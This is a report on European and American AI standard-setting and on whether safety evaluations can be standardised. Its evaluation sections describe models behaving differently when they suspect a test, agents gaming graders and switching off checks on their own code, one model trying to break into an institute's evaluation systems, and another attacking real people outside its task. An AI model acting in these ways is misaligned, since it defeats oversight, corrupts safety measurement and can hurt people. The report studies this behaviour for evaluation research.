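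The Commission replied that its own expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that develop AI and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weaker one against disclosing them, because a Microsoft engineer could continue to write standards after the public learned where she worked. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

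CEN and CENELEC responded in an annex that they had done more to inform the public than was usual for other standards. They pointed to JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter explains the progress of each draft and reported the experts' concerns about the October shortcuts, but it does not identify which experts or companies wanted a particular clause.

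Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

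The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant lost its case against the Commission but gained official support for part of its argument, though the suggestions are not binding.

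The Commission has at least one practical way to act on them. Its request on AI already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped different groups take part. A future request could require them to publish those reports and include figures on the experts' employers.

### Who may read the standards?

The Court of Justice's 2024 ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* went further than the Ombudsman could, but only for finished standards. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue because they formed part of EU law. It did not decide whether the same interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as Anjinho pointed out to the Commission in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

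The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. Until then, the Commission says, it must refuse requests for preparatory documents if releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

On that reading, people should have been able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, though making a request and waiting is less convenient than reading a free copy online. Access still matters to a rejected job applicant who wants to know what procedures the hiring company followed. She could read the standard, but would have no right to the minutes explaining why it left something out.

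The Commission's distinction makes legal sense because drafts are not binding, but it means that the clearest right of access begins only when the text is final. People can see drafts earlier, through national standards bodies during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the important choices.

National bodies sell standards, and the Commission's concern about the business model suggests that this income is important. If the texts were free, companies or taxpayers might have to pay more towards writing them. Higher fees for taking part would be a poor solution, because they would exclude the organisations that already find it hardest to attend.

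### From six years to four

In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised to revise the EU's standard-setting system to make it faster and more inclusive, especially for small firms. It published the proposal on 6 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time from six years to four.

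Even four years would have been too slow for the AI Act. EN 18286, the AI committee's first standard, took less than three and a half years from the first request to citation, but was still late because the original deadline allowed less than two. If the average covers the same stages, the standard was already faster than the new target. For laws like the AI Act, it would help more if legislators set realistic dates at the start.

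The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards bodies and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also let companies use interim results to help show conformity. The hiring company, for example, could have relied on an advanced draft of the accuracy standard while it waited for the final version. But companies might build their products around a draft and then resist changes that outsiders proposed in the public enquiry.

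Another part would allow more use of technical specifications from outside the European system and let other standards organisations contribute. This could bring in useful existing tests. But some of these organisations may have fewer places for consumers or unions, so the effect on participation depends heavily on the conditions the EU attaches.

EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the plan would give smaller companies more representation. But SMEunited, which represents small firms, warned in a press release published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce the role of standards to supporting EU legislation, although companies also use them for commercial purposes. On 3 December it joined two other organisations in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal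 for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation.

CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* accepts the need for timely standards but, on behalf of consumers, puts inclusiveness and transparency ahead of speed. ANEC wants clearer requests and a permanent team inside the Commission, with specialists from several fields, to assess the results. The AI drafts support this argument, because officials identified basic problems of scope and detail in February 2025, 21 months after the first request, and could have saved time by finding them sooner.

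### The same test for NIST

NIST's procedure is simpler, and in some ways more open. NIST put the full text of AI 800-2, its draft on benchmarks, online for free and invited comments from anyone, in any form, for 60 days. People could comment by email without joining a committee or going through a national body.

She would find it harder to learn what others had asked for. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, although it warned that emails might be disclosed publicly. Some commenters, including EPIC and the Princeton researchers, released theirs anyway. Without the rest, readers cannot tell whether a sound technical objection or a developer's complaint about cost led to a later change.

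| Question | European AI standards | NIST AI 800-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the draft? | Yes, through national bodies during the public enquiry | Yes, free online |
| Can outsiders see who shaped the first draft? | CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers | NIST mentions work with leading American AI organisations |
| Who decides on the final text? | National standards bodies | NIST |
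| Is the final text free? | Usually for sale; the Commission accepts a duty to disclose cited standards | NIST publishes its guidance free |

Industry also has influence in the United States before the public sees a draft. NIST says AI 800-2 reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating advanced models with leading American AI organisations. That experience probably made the advice more practical, but nobody balanced those partners with consumer groups or unions, which a consensus standards body would have to attempt.

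The European standards have more legal force, which is a good reason to expect more openness from their writers. A company can ignore AI 800-2, while a cited European standard can shift the burden of proof onto a rejected applicant. Still, publishing the comments on AI 800-2 would take NIST little effort and would give outsiders more information than they have about the government's secret framework for testing advanced models.

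NIST can decide without a vote, but that has not guaranteed speed either. More than eight months after comments on AI 800-2 closed, there was still no sign of a final version.

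## Can a standard yet say what counts as a good safety evaluation?

A standard can already specify how to run, analyse and report a safety evaluation, but nobody knows enough to specify which results would show that a capable model is safe. People who want to standardise evaluation soon and people who want to wait both have good evidence, partly because they have different parts of the work in mind.

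### The case for waiting

The main worry is that a committee will standardize a test method while it is still poor, and that companies will then organize staff, software and contracts around it. The problem would be worse in Europe, where a developer that followed a cited standard would be presumed to comply with the law, and so would have a legal reason to keep running the old test but no legal reason to switch to a better one.

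Hardly anyone seems to oppose all evaluation standards, but several people and organisations have milder reservations. NIST's outline for a testing standard leaves particular methods to an appendix because the field is changing fast. John Bailey of AEI prefers mandatory transparency to detailed rules for the same reason. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* describes part of CAISI's job as making progress on open questions in measurement.

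The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to grade a test automatically can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily rather than what they want to know. A standards committee could make the same mistake, because it is much easier to write a clause about multiple-choice questions than one about whether a model can manipulate somebody over several weeks.

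### The case for starting now

Without a standard, each developer chooses its own tests and settings and decides which results to publish. A buyer or regulator then cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or was just given an easier test. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, expects evaluations to be easier to compare if government institutes agree on methods. TechNet raised a similar concern about the Illinois audits, objecting that auditors would have no national standards.

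Mathematics provides an example of poor reporting. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and leave out its failures. If a company announces that its model solved four open problems, readers need to know whether the model tried five or 500. Tao also objected that companies often do not disclose how much the work cost, how much humans helped, or how much of the solution had already been published. The paper adds that different models rarely attempt the same problems.

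Supporters of early standards can also answer the worry about lock-in by pointing out that developers are already releasing models, which must be judged somehow. Without a common method, each company's own habits become the standard for its products, and outsiders have no part in choosing them.

### How quickly a test wears out

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from one another.

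The two scores do not come from exactly the same test, because Epoch revised Tier 4 in between. Still, the benchmark went from very hard to nearly useless for ranking leading models in 14 months. EN 18286, on quality management, took almost three and a half years from request to citation, and the European average is six years. If a committee had begun a standard based on Tier 4 on the day the tier launched and had worked as fast as the drafters of EN 18286, developers could have relied on the standard from about December 2028, more than two years after the test stopped being useful.

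Epoch already has a harder benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system has a budget of $300 and must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the others solved none. But even this benchmark will become less useful, because later models may learn the published proofs in training.

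Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A low score on a good test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a perfect score shows only that the ability is at least as great as the test can measure. If a standard had required stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 80 per cent, every new leading model would soon have needed them. The rule would still have protected people, but it could not have distinguished a fairly dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

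This is a strong argument against naming a particular benchmark in a standard, but a much weaker one against standardising the testing method, since randomised trials and separate test sets are older than language models and are still useful. A standard could require a test that the best current models do not fully pass, and leave an agency to keep a list of suitable tests. The agency would need enough staff to update the list several times a year.

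### Models that suspect a test

AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

An evaluator may accurately measure how a model behaves when it suspects a test, yet still know little about how it behaves in ordinary use. This threatens the test's external validity.

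However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, which is harder to measure. Anthropic tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

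*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice, who calls it tentative, picked the change of wording that had seemed most telling, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

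*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. The study compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long test tasks with how they made similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved performance in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

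An evaluator cannot simply adjust the score, because the error could go in either direction. If the pattern in peralice's experiment held generally, real misconduct would be almost five times as common as the test results indicated, whereas the pattern at OpenAI would mean that the results overstated the danger. A standard could still require evaluators to run the same task with different hints about its purpose and report how much the results change.

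Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a better check, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. But only the developer and its customers have records of real use, and an outside evaluator would need access to them. The best available check on validity therefore makes independent evaluation more dependent on the company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits) and explains where each falls short.

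Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. Dismissing such cases would have meant ignoring the behaviour behind the original incident.

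### Agents that cheat

A model can also get a high score without doing what the test is supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's old transcripts for such cases. Their paper, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

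The agents cheated in two ways. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, for instance on the internet. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring system without solving the problem, for instance by switching off the checks on its own code. On an internal test of skill in exploiting known software flaws, agents succeeded by cheating in 4.8 per cent of transcripts, crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating accounted for 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. These are minimum figures, as the tool may have missed some cases.

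An error of a few tenths of a point hardly matters when one model is far ahead. An error of 4.8 points would be larger than the 3-point lead in the hiring example, and it could change the order of two models because one may cheat more than the other.

Cheating can be hard to catch by hand. If it affects 0.3 per cent of transcripts, someone who reads 100 at random has a 26 per cent chance of seeing a case, and would have to read about 1,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. NIST therefore recommends using AI tools to help review transcripts, and asks evaluators to report how they did the review.

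AISI has also found cheating attempts in its tests. In one cyber evaluation, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The run was worthless as a measure of hacking skill, but it was more informative than the planned test about what the model does when it cannot succeed honestly.

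Hamin and Edelman want evaluators to agree, for each benchmark, on what an agent may and may not do. Now one laboratory may allow internet access and another may block it, and both publish their scores under the benchmark's name. Shared rules would fix this without committing anyone to the benchmark for longer than it is useful.

### What published scores leave out

The best evidence that evaluation needs common rules comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that collects public test results in a single format and marks what is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

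For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Nearly 94 per cent omitted the temperature setting, and almost 96 per cent omitted the maximum length of an answer. Every record of an agent test lacked the plan and limits under which the agent had worked. Benchmark documentation was also thin. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the information the tool checks for, or about three of 28 fields.

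In 180 cases where developers and outside testers both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic details and the developers filled in none. A developer may have kept the settings in its own files, but readers cannot use those to check the score.

Results for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark came from a single party, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. If two firms each ran the first hiring model once on the same 100 applications, their scores would be more than 5 points apart over a third of the time.

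The figures give less support to the claim that developers grade themselves. When only one party has reported a result, that party is often not the developer. The developer was the only source for about 15 per cent of the results on agent benchmarks and under 1 per cent of those on safety benchmarks. However, these figures cover only public benchmarks. Most of the uplift studies and weapons tests that developers run before a release never enter such a collection, and developers have far more control over what others see of them.

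Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers containing 730 separate recommendations on evaluation, and they point out that evaluators have mostly not taken up earlier documentation forms. They argue that the problem is coordination, and they do not call for another standard. They expect software that fills in the fields automatically to do more than another checklist. This is persuasive for details such as temperature, which a program can record without extra work, but less so for the reasons behind a choice of test, which somebody has to write down.

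### What a standard can settle now

Reporting is the easiest part to standardise, because evaluators can agree on what to disclose even when they disagree about which test is best. A full record also makes it easier to identify which old results to distrust if a method later turns out to be weak. The remaining dispute is over how flexible a report template should be. AISI reports that members of the International Network and AI companies could not agree on this because evaluations vary so much. A short list of compulsory disclosures, with the rest optional, would cover the worst gaps that Reuel and colleagues found.

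Statistics is also ready. The formulas for uncertainty do not depend on which model an evaluator tests, and NIST has already published worked guidance.

The terms used in evaluations need clear definitions soon. For example, the figures of 96 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 are both called "evaluation awareness". The first counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and the second counts cases in which that awareness affected a choice. A reader could easily mistake them for conflicting estimates of the same thing. Committees are good at settling such definitions, and Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating would be a sensible starting point.

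A standard can set requirements for evaluators too. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice already lists qualifications, such as a doctorate, but these are indirect evidence that someone can run a good test. Accreditation bodies in other fields send laboratories identical samples and compare their results. An AI version might give each evaluator the same transcripts, with 20 planted cases of cheating, and count how many they find. The organisers could change the cases every year, so the requirement would stay useful after a particular test became outdated.

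### What has to wait

Risk thresholds are not ready, partly because governments have not agreed how much harm to accept and partly because they lack a reliable way to convert a test score into an amount of harm. Members of the International Network have not even agreed whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm.

Suppose that a dangerous project has five steps, and that access to a model raises a novice's chance of completing one of them from 40 to 70 per cent, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If the novice has a 90 per cent chance at each of the other four steps, the chance of completing the whole project rises from 26 to 46 per cent. If the chance at each of the other steps is 10 per cent, it rises from 0.004 to 0.007 per cent. An uplift study of the one step would give the same result in both cases, so a committee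 that wrote a limit of 30 points into a standard would be guessing about the other four.

Developers can still set thresholds before the science is better. A company can choose a cautious one, give its reasons and change it next month. A formal standard is much slower to correct, and following it could protect a company whose model later proved more dangerous than the committee had assumed.

Standards for tests of a model's tendencies are further off. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left such tests out of its guidance. Test awareness is the most obvious obstacle, because the evidence is mixed even on the direction of the error. Sampling is also an obstacle. The hiring company can draw its test questions from last year's applications, but nobody has a list of all the situations in which an agent might break a rule, and those situations change whenever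 people find new uses for agents.

The behaviour may also be rare. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A standard could require evaluators to disclose how many situations they tried and how they chose them, but it could not yet specify how many are enough.

### Do standards change what companies do?

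All of this assumes that a good standard would improve evaluations, which may be true but which nobody has measured. In a January 2026 report for NIST, Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, proposed a way to measure this. She found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it was descriptive. Nobody had applied her method to AI standards, and she reports no measured effects.

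Her method begins with a theory of change, a term from the evaluation of public programmes. The people who want a standard write down in advance the steps by which it is supposed to work: the experts' time, the drafting, the published document, its adoption, and the final goal, such as fewer harmful errors. Each step needs its own data. If nothing improves, the data may show whether companies never adopted the standard or adopted it without benefit.

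Adoption of a standard is hard to measure. Lane suggests counting its purchases, downloads and citations, surveying companies, and checking whether what they publish matches the standard. Downloads are weak evidence of adoption, because a company may download a standard and ignore it.

Estimating what would have happened without the standard is harder. Suppose some companies adopt a standard for reporting test results and others do not.

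| | Results with full settings, before | Results with full settings, a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted the standard | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Companies that did not | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The adopters improved by 40 points, but the other companies improved by 25, perhaps because new software recorded the settings for them. Subtracting 25 from 40 gives an estimated effect of 15 points, a method economists call difference in differences. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 30, because the adopters started 15 points ahead. Difference in differences works only if both groups would have improved equally without the standard, and companies that volunteer for a standard may already have been trying harder.

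The tool from Reuel and colleagues could supply baseline figures from before a reporting standard is introduced, which Lane considers important to collect. But it would measure paperwork, and a safety standard is meant to prevent harm. If catastrophes are as rare as we hope, no study could show that a standard had reduced them. Researchers would have to use an indirect measure, such as whether evaluators who follow the standard find more planted faults than those who don't.

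There may also be too few companies to compare. One design Lane lists compares organisations just above and just below a rule's cutoff. Illinois applies its main duties to developers with revenues above $500 million, but only a handful of companies build the models covered. She acknowledges that a full evaluation will sometimes be impossible and that benefits can take a long time to appear. In agricultural research, the most common delay was 11 to 20 years, although she thinks AI may show results sooner.

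Hiring tools in Europe are a better subject, because there are many more of them and the new duties apply only to versions launched or significantly changed from 2 December 2027. Researchers could compare the error rates of tools from before and after that date, allowing for companies that rush a launch to avoid the rules. This would measure the combined effect of the law and its standards. To separate the two, researchers would also need to know which companies had followed a standard, and they would have to start collecting the data before the date.
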